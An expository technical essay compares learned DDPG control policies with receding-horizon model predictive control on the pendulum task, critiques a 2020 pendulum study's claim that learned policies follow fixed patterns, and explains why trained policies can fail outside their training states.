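# Learned control policies and receding-horizon replanning under unforeseen conditions

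## The two ways of controlling a system, and what can be unforeseen

A controller is a program or device that sets, many times a second, what a machine does next, such as how much torque a motor applies or how far a valve opens. Two research communities, working largely apart, developed different ways of building one. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually adjusts a rule that gives an action for every situation. The finished rule then runs on the machine. In model predictive control (MPC), which chemical plants and oil refineries have used since the 1980s, the controller instead uses a model of the machine to compute a short plan at every step, and carries out only the plan's first action. MPC is also called receding-horizon control because the end of the plan moves forward with each step.

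Designers of either kind of controller have to make assumptions about the conditions it will meet. The two methods use those assumptions at different times, so a wrong assumption causes different problems in each.

### The pendulum

A rigid rod hangs from a motorized pivot, and the task is to swing the rod upright and keep it there. In the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, part of a widely used library of test problems, the *state* consists of the rod's angle θ, measured from upright, and its angular velocity ω. The *action* $a$ is the motor's torque, anywhere between −2 and 2 newton-metres. Each run starts at a random angle with a small random velocity and lasts 200 steps.

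The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for disturbances, meaning outside influences that the controller did not choose. For a uniform rod of one kilogram and one metre, with gravity rounded to 10 m/s², Newton's law gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,\ddot\theta = 5\sin\theta + a$$

Gravity exerts a torque of up to 5 newton-metres on the rod, but the motor can exert only 2, so the motor can hold the rod no more than about 24 degrees away from hanging straight down. To reach the top, the controller has to swing the rod back and forth to build up speed, which sometimes means moving it away from the goal.

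A *reward* scores each step. Farama Foundation's formula is

$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.001\,a^2)$$

so the best possible value is zero, for a rod that stands upright and still with the motor off, and the worst is about −16.3. Control engineers usually write the same thing as a *cost* to minimise, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The total reward over a run is the *return*. Many algorithms discount it, multiplying a reward that lies $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with γ slightly below one.

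*Open-loop control* would compute a list of 200 torques in advance and play it back, but even a tiny error in the starting angle would make it fail. A *feedback* controller measures the state as it runs and bases each action on the measurement. A *policy* is a rule of this kind, a function from states to actions.

### DDPG: the work before the run

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They started from an algorithm that had learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of every button press and choosing the one with the highest value. This method does not carry over to motors, because an arm with seven joints and only three torque levels per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and real torques vary continuously. DDPG therefore trains two neural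 networks together. The *critic*, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the current policy afterwards. The *actor*, $\mu(s)$, is the policy and gives a single action for each state.

At every step of training the program does the following:

1. It feeds the current state to the actor, adds random noise to the output, and applies the result: $a_t = \mu(s_t) + \text{noise}$.
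2. It stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a *replay buffer*, a memory that holds the latest million such transitions.
3. It draws 64 transitions from the buffer at random and computes for each a target value, $y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$, where $s'$ is the next state and γ is 0.99. It then adjusts the critic so that the average of $(y - Q(s,a))^2$ shrinks.
4. It adjusts the actor's weights φ along the critic's gradient, $\nabla_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\phi\,\mu(s)$, taken at $a = \mu(s)$ and averaged over the 64 states.
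5. It moves $Q'$ and $\mu'$, which are slow copies of the two networks, a thousandth of the way towards the originals.

The target in step 3 sets the value of an action equal to the reward received now plus the discounted value of the state that follows. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* explains that old transitions remain usable because this relation should hold for every transition, whichever policy produced it. Drawing transitions at random also helps, because successive moments of one swing closely resemble each other and networks learn badly from a stream of near-duplicates. Without the slow copies, each adjustment of the critic would also shift the target that the critic is supposed to approach. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the copies, learning was very poor in many of their tasks.

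The policy improves in step 4. Suppose the rod is rising towards the top too fast. If the critic's estimate increases as the torque becomes more negative, the update shifts the actor's output towards braking for that state and similar ones. The procedure uses no equation for a pendulum. The actor learns from the critic's slopes, including any errors in them, and the critic learns only from the buffer. The states and conditions met in training, and how often each occurred, make up the *training distribution*. Anything rare or absent in it is *out-of-distribution*.

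The noise in step 1 is there for exploration, because without it a deterministic policy would keep trying much the same thing. The noise, the critic and the buffer are all dropped at run time, leaving only the actor with its weights frozen. In the original experiments, the actor was a network with two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units.

On the pendulum, a learned policy performs about as well as a planner as long as conditions resemble those of training. Lillicrap and colleagues scaled their scores so that random torques earned 0 and a planner with full access to the simulator's physics earned 1. DDPG averaged 0.946 over five training runs, and its best run reached 1.021. It did much worse on some of the harder tasks, scoring 0.272 on a cart that has to balance two poles joined end to end, so the pendulum result should not be generalized to other tasks.

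### MPC: the work at every step

The planner in that comparison was a model predictive controller. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of lecture notes from Yonsei University, describes the method as a cycle of four steps. The controller estimates the current state, searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, and applies the first action. It then takes new measurements and repeats the cycle with the horizon moved one step forward.

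The search in the second operation is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, a_i) + \Phi(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = \text{the measured state}, \qquad x_{i+1} = \hat f(x_i, a_i), \qquad |a_i| \le 2$$

The symbols $x_i$ are predicted states, not real ones. The *prediction model* $\hat f$ is the controller's version of the dynamics, and the *model error* is the difference between it and the real system. The function ℓ gives the cost of one step, and the *horizon* $N$ is the number of steps the plan covers. The terminal cost Φ estimates the cost of everything that happens after the plan ends. The last condition keeps the plan within the motor's limits.

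The horizon matters for the pendulum because a plan of only a few steps ends before the benefit of swinging the rod back down arrives. The optimal short plan therefore pushes the rod towards the top and lets it stall part of the way up. A longer horizon prevents this, as does a terminal cost that is lower when the rod is moving faster. The planner of Lillicrap and colleagues covered between 250 and 600 milliseconds, depending on the task. At each step, it shifted the previous plan in time and improved it once instead of solving the whole problem again.

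When nobody can write down a system's equations, a network can learn a prediction model from data, called a *world model*. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) uses one such system, TD-MPC2, which compresses the measured state into a list of numbers and uses learned networks to predict how these numbers will change and what reward will follow. In its full form, the planner draws 512 candidate action sequences at a time, scores each by running it through the world model, and concentrates the next draw around the best. The two approaches are less separate than their textbook versions suggest, since this planner also uses a learned critic as its terminal cost and takes some of its candidates from a learned policy.

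Planning adds computation time to each step. On a standard set of simulated movement tasks, Goh and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 took 27.3 milliseconds per step with its planner and 1.9 milliseconds with its learned policy alone. A machine keeps moving while its planner computes, so a slow planner applies an action meant for a state that has already passed.

### What the two have in common, and what they store

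Both methods produce feedback controllers. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes both in one notation and points out that MPC also defines a policy, since it takes a state, solves an optimisation problem and returns the first action of the solution. With a perfect model, terminal cost and solver, that policy would be the best possible, and perfect training would lead DDPG to an equally good one.

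A frozen actor's weights stay the same, but its output changes whenever the measured state changes. If the rod is knocked sideways, the next torque will be different, with no retraining or planning. The claim that DDPG learns fixed patterns, which rests on a pendulum experiment, therefore can't mean that it learns a predetermined motion. It could mean that the mapping from states to actions is fixed, which is true, but this is equally true of a plain MPC controller whose model and cost function nobody changes.

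The two methods differ mainly in when they compute the action and what they store. DDPG does nearly all its computing beforehand and stores the result as network weights. The pendulum's physics, the goal and the torque limit all shape those weights, but no one can find the number for gravity among them and change it. MPC stores a model, a cost function and a list of constraints separately, and combines them at each step to compute the action. Reiter and colleagues accordingly list adaptability as inherent in MPC, while reinforcement learning "needs retraining". They call the comparison simplified. It is, because a stored model helps with a change only if something updates the model.

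### Six things that may be unforeseen

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, criticize researchers for calling a method robust after testing it under only one or two kinds of change. They sort changes by which part of the interaction changes: the starting states, the observations, the way the policy is implemented, the dynamics or the reward. The ranking of methods varied with the part that changed, both in published benchmarks and in their own small experiments. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark with more than 60 tasks, likewise includes disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and dynamics. Tests on it revealed weaknesses in the current learning algorithms evaluated.

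A slightly different division is more useful for comparing a trained policy with a planner. It groups unforeseen conditions by the information a controller would need to respond to them. For instance, a push and a steady wind both change how the state evolves, but a controller needs far less information to handle the push.

**An unforeseen starting state** only needs to be measured. The planner then uses it as $x_0$, and the actor takes it as input. To perform well from there, the planner needs a model that is accurate in that region and a long enough horizon, and the actor needs training that covered the region. Training covers more states than the ones it starts from. Farama Foundation's pendulum starts at no more than 1 radian per second, but the rod moves much faster during a swing, so training may already have included states like a start at 5 radians per second. Changing the starting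 state therefore does not necessarily test anything out-of-distribution.

**A brief push** leaves the system with the same control problem, starting from a new state. The rod's angle and velocity are different, but the dynamics have not changed, so neither controller needs to detect that a push took place. Lee describes a walking robot's recovery from a push similarly, as the same task begun from a disturbed state. The push can, however, put the system in a state that training did not cover, or one from which no action can recover it. Lee gives the example of a cart moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. It needs 25 centimetres to stop, so if only 15 centimetres remain before the limit, no controller can stop it in time.

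**A lasting disturbance**, such as a steady wind, is harder because the state no longer includes everything that affects the motion. The same angle, velocity and torque now lead to a different next state, and a single measurement can't show why. Near the top, a controller designed for still air might apply a torque of $-k\theta$ plus some damping. With a steady wind torque $d$, the rod comes to rest where $5\theta - k\theta + d = 0$, so $\theta = d/(k-5)$. For $k = 15$ and $d = 0.5$, it leans by about 3 degrees. A trained actor behaves roughly like this near the top, and so does a planner whose model has no wind in it. Replanning every few milliseconds does not help, because every new plan also leaves out the wind.

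To remove the lean, a controller needs an estimate of the wind, which requires memory. MPC already predicts the next state, so it can compare that prediction with what happened, but someone still has to build an estimator that turns the difference into a wind term in the model. A learned policy needs either a wind measurement or a recent history of states and actions in its input, along with training in which the wind varied. The DDPG actor described above has neither.

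**Changed dynamics**, such as a heavier rod, a worn bearing or a weaker motor, alter what each action does. Adapting requires the new value of whatever changed. An engineer who knows that value can enter it into a planner's model, and the next plan will use it. Without it, the planner optimises for the old dynamics, and Lee warns that an optimiser may even favour actions that exploit the model's errors.

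The usual remedy for learned policies is *domain randomisation*, which means training in simulators whose physical properties vary from run to run, so that one policy has to handle a range of masses, frictions and delays. A policy that receives only the current state must compromise across that range. Reiter and colleagues note that a policy that also receives some history can infer the current dynamics and adjust its actions without changing its weights. Both versions assume that the real machine lies within the range of the simulated ones.

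Corrupted measurements undermine both methods because each reacts to the measured state rather than the true one. If the noise is random, a filter can weigh each new reading against the model's prediction, but this requires a rough estimate of how large the noise is. MPC installations commonly include such a filter. A learned policy can also use one, or it can be trained on noisy readings.

A constant bias is harder to handle. If the angle sensor reads 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) too high, rewriting the equation for the rod near the top in terms of the readings adds a constant term of −0.5 newton-metres. The readings alone can't distinguish this bias from a steady wind, so an estimator that corrects for wind would hold the *reading* at zero and leave the rod tilted. Telling the two apart requires a second source of information, such as another sensor. Tests of this kind of fault seem to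 be scarce. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their survey had changed the observations.

**A changed goal or constraint** is the only case in which measuring the pendulum doesn't help. If the rod should now stand 30 degrees off vertical, somebody has to tell the controller. A planner can be given the change directly, because the target appears in its cost function and the limits appear among its constraints. In Lee's braking example, the cart measures the position of a moving wall at each cycle, forecasts where the wall will be, and brakes earlier if the wall comes closer. The ordinary DDPG actor has no input for a target. Its weights were trained on a reward for the old goal, so a new goal requires new training, which Reiter and colleagues say may require a whole new set of data. Designers can avoid this by making the target an extra input and varying it during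 training, but they then have to foresee that the goal might change, even if they don't know what the new goal will be.

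## The pendulum experiment behind the claim of fixed patterns

Hao and Han (2020), in *Data Driven Control with Learned Dynamics*, trained a DDPG actor on the pendulum and compared it with a form of MPC. The actor moved the rod along much the same path in each run, which they called a "pre-designed" pattern, while the MPC planner's paths varied. They argued that a controller that replans should therefore be more robust in unforeseen conditions. The observation is plausible, but it doesn't support the argument, mainly because their planner was as fixed as the actor.

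### A planner with a learned linear model

The planner had no equations for the pendulum, so it had to learn a model from data. *Deep Learning of Koopman Representation for Control* (Han, Hao and Vaidya, 2020) describes the method, Deep Koopman Representation for Control (DKRC). It builds on Bernard Koopman's 1931 idea that a nonlinear system can look linear if one tracks enough functions of its state.

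Suppose a system has two variables, $u$ and $v$, where $u$ halves at every step and the next $v$ equals $v + u^2$. The $u^2$ term makes the system nonlinear. But $u^2$ shrinks to a quarter at every step, so if it is tracked as a third variable, each update is a sum of constant multiples of the three variables. An exact description of the pendulum in this form would need infinitely many functions like $u^2$. DKRC approximates it with eight, which a neural network ψ learns.

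The network turns the three readings $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \omega)$ into eight numbers, and the program subtracts the values for the upright, motionless rod, $x^*$. This gives $z = \psi(x) - \psi(x^*)$. Training adjusts the network and two matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that

$$z_{t+1} \approx A z_t + B a_t$$

holds as closely as possible in the recorded data. An extra penalty keeps all eight numbers within the motor's influence. A further matrix, $C$, converts $z$ back into approximate readings, which the planner needs for its cost. At each step it solves

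$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \sum_i \left( z_i^\top C^\top Q\, C z_i + R\,a_i^2 \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_i| \le 2$$

where $Q$ and $R$ weight the errors and the torque. With a linear model and a quadratic cost, the problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that only looks best locally. Hao (2020), in *Data-Driven Control with Learned Dynamics*, a master's thesis that covers the same experiment, gives a horizon of six steps. At 0.05 seconds per step, each plan looks 0.3 seconds ahead.

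### What they ran and what they saw

The experiment tested both methods on the standard pendulum task, with its usual torque limit and cost function. DDPG trained for 50,000 epochs and DKRC for 70. The DKRC model needed only 2,000 recorded transitions, the equivalent of ten 200-step runs.

That is a large difference in training effort, but the ratio of about 700 to one means little because an epoch isn't the same amount of work in the two methods. Han and colleagues themselves say the two learning processes are hard to compare. Hao and Han also gave DDPG a discount factor of 0.9, where Lillicrap and colleagues had used 0.99. At 0.9, a reward one second ahead counts for 12% of its value instead of 82%. That seems a handicap in a task where the rod has to swing away from the goal before it can reach it.

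The first test used five starting positions: hanging straight down, horizontal on either side, and 10 degrees to either side of upright. The rod always started at a speed of 1 radian per second. Both controllers handled all five positions and used similar strategies from most of them. When the rod started on the right, DDPG got it to the top sooner. However, DDPG never brought the rod exactly upright and had to keep applying some torque to hold it at a small lean.

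A slight error in the network's output near the top would explain the lean. A constant error $b$ has the same effect as the wind torque in the earlier example and tilts the rod by $b/(k-5)$. DKRC's design avoids this error because $z$ is zero at the goal and the torque that minimizes its objective there is also zero. So the planner was more precise at a goal known in advance, which is useful but doesn't show how either method handles unforeseen conditions.

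The claim about patterns comes from a further 50 runs per controller with random starts, 10,000 steps in all. Hao and Han plotted the rod's speed against its angle at every step. DDPG's points fell on a few narrow paths and seemed fewer, while DKRC's covered more of the plot. They took the narrow paths as a sign that DDPG is deterministic and counted this in favour of its reliability. But they wrote that DDPG "cannot guarantee a viable solution for unforeseeable situations" in more complex systems, because its patterns come from past experience, and that a controller that replans locally would add robustness.

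### The planner is a fixed function too

Determinism can't distinguish the two controllers. DKRC's model, cost function and limits never changed during the tests, so the same state always led to the same torque.

For linear models, control theorists have known for a long time what the resulting function looks like. Bemporad (2000), in *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, gave an algorithm that works out the whole MPC law in advance. The law divides the space of states into regions and applies one linear formula in each:

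$$a = K_j z + g_j \quad \text{if } z \text{ lies in region } j$$

DKRC can have at most $3^6 = 729$ regions, because each of the six planned torques is at its upper limit, at its lower limit or somewhere between. At run time the controller would only look up the region and evaluate the formula. Bemporad notes that the precomputed version has all of MPC's stability and performance properties.

Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, proved that neural networks built from rectifier units, which output the larger of zero and their input, can represent any such law exactly. They wanted a compact way to store the law on cheap hardware, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints. *Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive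 control laws* (2024) extends the result to networks built from another type of unit, which usually need fewer layers.

Suppose an engineer replaced the optimiser in Hao and Han's planner with a second network that stores the 729 or fewer formulas and takes the output of ψ as its input. The result would be a frozen network that maps readings to torques without planning, just like DDPG's actor. In the 50 runs it would trace exactly the same varied paths as DKRC did. The variety therefore comes from the mapping that DKRC's model and cost function define, which differs from the one DDPG learned, and not from planning at run time.

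Real planners often depart from this picture in one respect. To save time, many of them don't solve each problem fully. They start from the previous plan, improve it a few times and apply the result, which engineers call a *warm start*. Karapetyan, Balta and colleagues (2023), in *On the Finite-Time Behavior of Suboptimal Linear Model Predictive Control*, write the new plan $p_k$ as

$$p_k = \mathcal{T}^{\,\ell}(x_k,\, p_{k-1})$$

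where $\mathcal{T}$ is one improvement by the solver and ℓ is the number of improvements per step. The torque now depends on the previous plan as well as the state, so a rod that arrives at the same angle and speed by two different routes may receive two different torques.

This is still deterministic, because the same state and the same old plan always give the same new plan. Each improvement shrinks the distance to the exact solution by at least a constant factor, so the old plan has less influence the longer the solver runs. In *A Lyapunov Function for the Combined System-Optimizer Dynamics*, Zanelli, Tran-Dinh and Diehl (2020) analyse the nonlinear case in the same way, treating the machine and the unfinished solver as a single system. They prove that this system settles at its target if the control steps are short enough and the solver starts close enough to the exact solution.

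A warm start can affect the path more visibly in nonlinear problems. A hanging rod can begin its swing to the left or to the right at equal cost, and a planner that starts from its last plan tends to keep the direction in that plan. But the warm start gives the controller no information about wind or a heavier rod, because it carries over only the previous plan. DKRC's problem has a single exact solution, so if the solver runs to completion, the starting guess makes no practical difference.

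### Why good paths look alike

Similar paths may simply be good ones. The pendulum's energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{6}\omega^2 + 5\cos\theta$$

and it changes at the rate $a\,\omega$, the torque times the speed. A rod hanging at rest has an energy of −5 joules, and a rod standing still at the top has +5. With a torque of at most 2, the motor adds no more than 2 joules per radian of movement, so the rod has to travel at least 5 radians to gain the missing 10 joules, although the top is only π radians away. All successful runs from the bottom therefore share the back-and-forth swing.

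The runs also have to finish in much the same way. A rod with exactly 5 joules coasts to the top and arrives with no speed left. On a plot of speed against angle, the states with this energy form a single curve, $\omega^2 = 30(1-\cos\theta)$. For the rod to arrive gently with little torque, the controller has to bring it close to this curve, wherever it started.

Control engineers do this on purpose. Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, shows in a lecture that one can swing up a simple pendulum by steering its energy to this value and then switching to a balancing controller near the top. For the pendulum here, the rule could be $a = c\,\omega\,(5 - E)$ with a positive constant $c$, cut off at the motor's limits. The motor pushes with the motion when the energy is too low and against it when the energy is too high, so the energy error shrinks whenever the rod is moving.

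*Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a pendulum on a cart. Under a fixed formula of this type, the pendulum converges to the curve from every starting state except hanging motionless. These runs would look more "pre-designed" than DDPG's if plotted in Hao and Han's way, even though the formula works from almost any starting state. The guarantee assumes that the formula contains the right physical constants. If the rod were heavier, the formula's target energy would be wrong. A fixed pattern can therefore be very robust to unforeseen starting states but vulnerable to changed dynamics.

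Optimal planning also tends to produce converging paths. Economists began proving *turnpike* theorems in the 1960s. The name comes from the American word for a motorway, because the fastest route for a long journey usually joins the motorway, wherever the journey begins. The survey *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the best solution over a long period spends most of its time near one steady state or set of states. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) explains that when a problem has this property, optimal paths are essentially independent of where they started, except near the beginning and the end.

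A planner with a good model and a long horizon might therefore have produced a narrower spread of paths than DKRC did. DKRC's horizon was 0.3 seconds, less than a fifth of the roughly 1.6 seconds the rod takes for one small free swing. Some of the variety in its paths may reflect this short horizon, or errors in its model, rather than skill at adapting. The returns and arrival times of the 50 runs could show whether its paths were better than DDPG's, but Hao and Han report neither.

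The number of visible points is also ambiguous. Both plots contain 10,000 measurements, so if one seems to have fewer, more of its points must overlap. This happens when a controller repeats a path, but also when it gets the pendulum to the top early and keeps it there.

Hao and Han supported their reading with a second plot, of what they call energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 + \cos\theta + a$, where $a$ is the torque. The values were lower in DKRC's runs, and Hao and Han concluded that DKRC minimises the energy directly. But torque isn't a form of energy, and the $\cos\theta$ term would need a coefficient of 15 for this pendulum. The rod's potential energy is also highest when it is upright, so a low total is a poor measure of success.

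### The random starts were not unforeseen

All five chosen starts lie within the range that the Farama Foundation's test problem uses for its ordinary random starts. Hao and Han don't show that any of their 50 random starts lay outside the training distribution, and they describe no push, wind or change to the rod. They also write that both DDPG and DKRC "can work for any arbitrary initial configuration."

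Their reports on DDPG are not entirely consistent. Han and colleagues say that on the same task DDPG couldn't finish within a short time and left "many failed trails" (presumably trials). Hao repeats this in one chapter of the thesis and reports the successful runs in another. Most likely, they trained DDPG more than once and got actors of different quality, which is common with this algorithm. With only one trained actor, we can't tell whether a difference in performance comes from the method or from luck in training.

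Hao reports that the planner, DKRC, succeeded in 98 of 100 random runs of the pendulum, but gives no matching count for DDPG.

### Corrupted readings

Hao and Han ran one test under conditions absent from both methods' training. They simulated a cyberattack on the sensors by multiplying the readings by a random factor between 0.6 and 1. DKRC succeeded in three of five runs and DDPG in none. Hao and Han credit DKRC's feedback loop, which lets it keep adjusting its actions.

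DDPG's actor is a feedback controller too, though, and Hao and Han describe no filter that would have protected the planner from bad readings.

The way the readings were corrupted makes the result even harder to interpret. Both controllers receive the angle as a cosine and a sine, and for any real angle the squares of these add up to one. Multiplying both by 0.8 makes the squares add up to 0.64, which is impossible for any rod position. If each reading had its own factor, the apparent angle would be wrong as well. DDPG fed these impossible values to its actor, and DKRC fed them to ψ, the network that produces its eight numbers. The test therefore mostly compares how two neural networks extrapolate to inputs unlike any in their training. A planner that represented the angle directly might have behaved quite differently.

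Five runs per controller is also very few. If the choice of controller had no effect on success, all three successes in the ten runs would still fall to DKRC one time in twelve. The criterion for success is also unclear, which matters because DDPG left the rod slightly tilted even with clean readings. The result is a reason to run a larger test, and a fair one would add ordinary sensor noise and a constant bias as separate conditions.

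### The lunar lander

In the study's second task, a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags using a main engine and side thrusters. The spacecraft has six state variables, and each run begins with a random push. Han and colleagues trained a DKRC model on 1,876 transitions from five runs, and show ten landings that start in different directions and all end at the target. In their view, the method coped with "the unforeseen situation."

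Hao and Han plotted the lander's planned path against its actual one. The two drifted apart while the craft carried out several steps of a plan, and came together again when the controller made a new one. This is evidence that replanning beats following an old plan. But DDPG's policy also uses feedback, and Hao and Han never ran it on the lander.

The lander may not have used MPC. Hao and Han say it did, but Han and colleagues say they used a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) for this task, and Hao's technical settings list an LQR with a horizon of 138 steps. An LQR computes its gains in advance from the linear model and only multiplies the measured state by them at run time. If the ten successful landings came from an LQR, a precomputed feedback rule handled the random pushes without replanning.

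### What remains of the argument

A policy's success in familiar situations still doesn't guarantee success in new ones. Hao and Han base this argument on the policy being learned from past experience. They don't demonstrate it, since DDPG failed only in the test with impossible readings. The same reasoning applies to DKRC, whose network and matrices also come from past data.

One of their side experiments shows how much the planner depends on its model. They gave the same kind of planner a linear model derived from the pendulum's equations, without the eight learned numbers. The planner worked only when the rod started within 23.4 degrees of upright with little speed. This is almost exactly the angle beyond which the motor can't hold the rod against gravity. Further out, the rod has to swing down first, but a model that is linear in the angle treats gravity as pushing the rod harder the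 further it gets from the top. Replanning at every step did not make up for that error.

The DKRC paper also compares the learned model with the physical one. It reports a correlation of 0.89 between a 3×3 block of $A$ and the matrix from the equations, and presents this as evidence that DKRC recovered the true dynamics. However, the identity matrix, which predicts that the state never changes, has a correlation of 0.87 with the same physical matrix. Most quantities change little within a twentieth of a second, so almost any sensible model would score well on this measure.

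A direct test of the original claim would have taken little work. The current version of the simulator lets users set the strength of gravity and the range of starting states. Someone could train both controllers at 10 m/s², raise gravity to 12 without giving either controller the new value, and count the successes over a few hundred runs and several trained actors. This would measure how much model error lowers the planner's success rate and how much unfamiliar dynamics lower the policy's.

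## Theory: why a trained policy can fail away from its training states

Hao and Han doubt DDPG because it learns from past experience, but all trained policies do, including those that cope well with new conditions. More specific reasons for failure come from the mathematics of DDPG and neural networks, and they are easiest to see in a system much simpler than the pendulum.

### A system described by one number

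Let the state be a single number $x$ that the controller should bring to zero. It changes according to

$$x' = 1.5x + u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $u$ is the action. Without control, $x$ grows by half at every step, much as a rod near upright falls faster the further it leans. To bring the state closer to zero, the controller has to push inwards with a force greater than $|x|/2$. The force can't exceed 1, so no controller can recover a start of size 2 or more, while every start below 2 is recoverable.

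Suppose that training covered only states up to 0.5 in size. There the policy learned $u = -1.5x$, which is ideal because it brings $x$ to zero in one step. Beyond 0.5, its output stays at 0.75 in size, directed inwards. From a start at 1.6, the state then goes

$$1.6 \to 1.65 \to 1.725 \to 1.84 \to 2.01$$

and is now beyond recovery. The policy pushed in the right direction throughout and had force to spare, but at 1.6 it needed more than 0.8 and applied only 0.75.

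An MPC planner that has the exact equation and minimises the squared distance from zero applies full force at first, and the state goes

$$1.6 \to 1.4 \to 1.1 \to 0.65 \to 0$$

Even a horizon of one step is enough for this. The planner needs no data from states near 1.6, because its equation holds there as it does at 0.4. This advantage comes from giving the planner a correct equation for states outside the policy's training data.

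Recovery doesn't require planning at run time. If the policy had continued its straight line beyond 0.5, with the output clipped at 1, it would have applied exactly the same actions as the planner. Recovery depends on the network's output where it has no data, and DDPG's training does little to control that output.

### The training signal follows the visits

DDPG adjusts its actor with a formula that Silver, Lever and colleagues derived in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014). The formula gives how the average return $J$ changes when training slightly changes the actor's weights φ.

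Write $V(s)$ for the discounted return from state $s$ under the current policy μ. A change in the weights affects $V(s)$ in two ways. It changes the action taken now, and it changes the actions in all later states. For a system whose next state $s'$ follows with certainty from the state and action, this gives

$$\nabla_\phi V(s) = \nabla_\phi\,\mu(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)} + \gamma\,\nabla_\phi V(s')$$

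The last term is the same quantity one step later, so the equation can replace it again and again:

$$\nabla_\phi V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \nabla_\phi\,\mu(s_t)\,\nabla_a Q(s_t,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s_t)}$$

Averaging over the starting states and collecting the terms that belong to the same state gives the *deterministic policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \int \rho(s)\, \nabla_\phi\,\mu(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\, ds$$

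The weight $\rho(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with a visit after $t$ steps counting $\gamma^t$. Each state contributes a direction in which to change the actor, and the update averages these directions, weighted by $\rho(s)$. Researchers had believed that no such gradient existed for deterministic policies, or that computing it required a model.

The derivation assumes that $V$ changes smoothly with the state, but it doesn't always. Silver and colleagues' proof requires random transitions whose probabilities vary smoothly with the action. Cai, Pan and Tang (2018), in *Deterministic Policy Gradients With General State Transitions*, studied systems without that randomness, like the one-number example, and showed that the gradient can be infinite. In one of their examples, it is finite only if the discount factor γ is below 1/4. They also proved that the gradient exists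 whenever γ is below $1/(nc)$, where $n$ is the number of state variables and $c$ is the largest rate at which any variable's next value changes with any variable's present value. For the policy that holds its output at 0.75, $c$ is 1.5, so the gradient is guaranteed to exist for discount factors below 2/3. DDPG usually uses 0.99. The gradient may still exist above the limit, and if it does, it has the same form and weights.

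DDPG makes a further approximation because the states in its replay buffer come from noisy and often outdated versions of the actor. Silver and colleagues' formula for this case replaces ρ with the distribution of states the exploring policy visits. It also drops the term for how a change in the actor's later behaviour changes $Q$. Since DDPG samples the buffer uniformly, each state's weight is its share of the buffer.

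If one in 10,000 transitions in the buffer comes from a certain region, only about one in 156 batches of 64 contains a transition from there, and that transition supplies a 64th of the update. A region absent from the buffer has no weight in the update. The actor still produces an output there, but only as a side effect of what it learned elsewhere.

The actor network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update that improves its action in a common state can worsen its action in a rare one. If the actor could store a separate action for every state, a rare state's small weight in training wouldn't matter much. The actor would learn slowly there, but updates for other states wouldn't change its action.

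Imani, Graves and White (2018) built a small example of such a conflict in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*. Each run begins in state S0, where action A0 leads to S1 and action A1 leads to S2. The best action is A0 in S1 and A1 in S2, but the actor receives identical inputs in both states, so it must treat them alike. The exploring policy usually chose A1, so S2 made up 37.5% of all visits and S1 only 12.5%.

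Imani and colleagues started with a nearly optimal actor and supplied the exact values, so the critic made no errors. Training still made the actor worse. Because S2 was visited often, the actor learned to choose A1 in both states, which lowered the value of being in S1. The actor then learned to avoid S1 and ended up choosing A1 everywhere. They found the same problem with deterministic policies and continuous actions. Their remedy gives a state extra weight if the policy being learned tends to lead there. This corrected the result in their example, but no reweighting can help with states that are missing from the data.

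Successful training can remove states from the training data. In the one-number system, the policy $u = -1.5x$ plus exploration noise produces a next state equal to the noise. If the noise never exceeds 0.5, a run that starts within 0.5 of zero never leaves that range. An early, less competent version of the actor may have moved further from zero, but the buffer holds only the latest million transitions, and Lillicrap and colleagues trained for up to 2.5 million steps. By the end, the buffer may contain only the states that a competent controller passes through. Starting some training runs at 1.6 would solve the problem here, but only if the designer thought to include them.

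### The critic's values and slopes

Where data exist, the actor depends on the critic's slope with respect to the action. Training fits the critic's values, but accurate values don't guarantee accurate slopes. If the critic's estimate differs from the true value by $0.01\sin(100a)$, the value is never off by more than 0.01, but the slope can be off by as much as 1. That is enough to move the actor in the wrong direction if the true slope is small.

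Silver and colleagues acknowledge that following an approximate critic may not improve the policy. They prove that the gradient stays exact if the critic has a particular linear form and training minimises the error in its slopes. DDPG's critic is a general neural network fitted to values, so the proof doesn't cover it.

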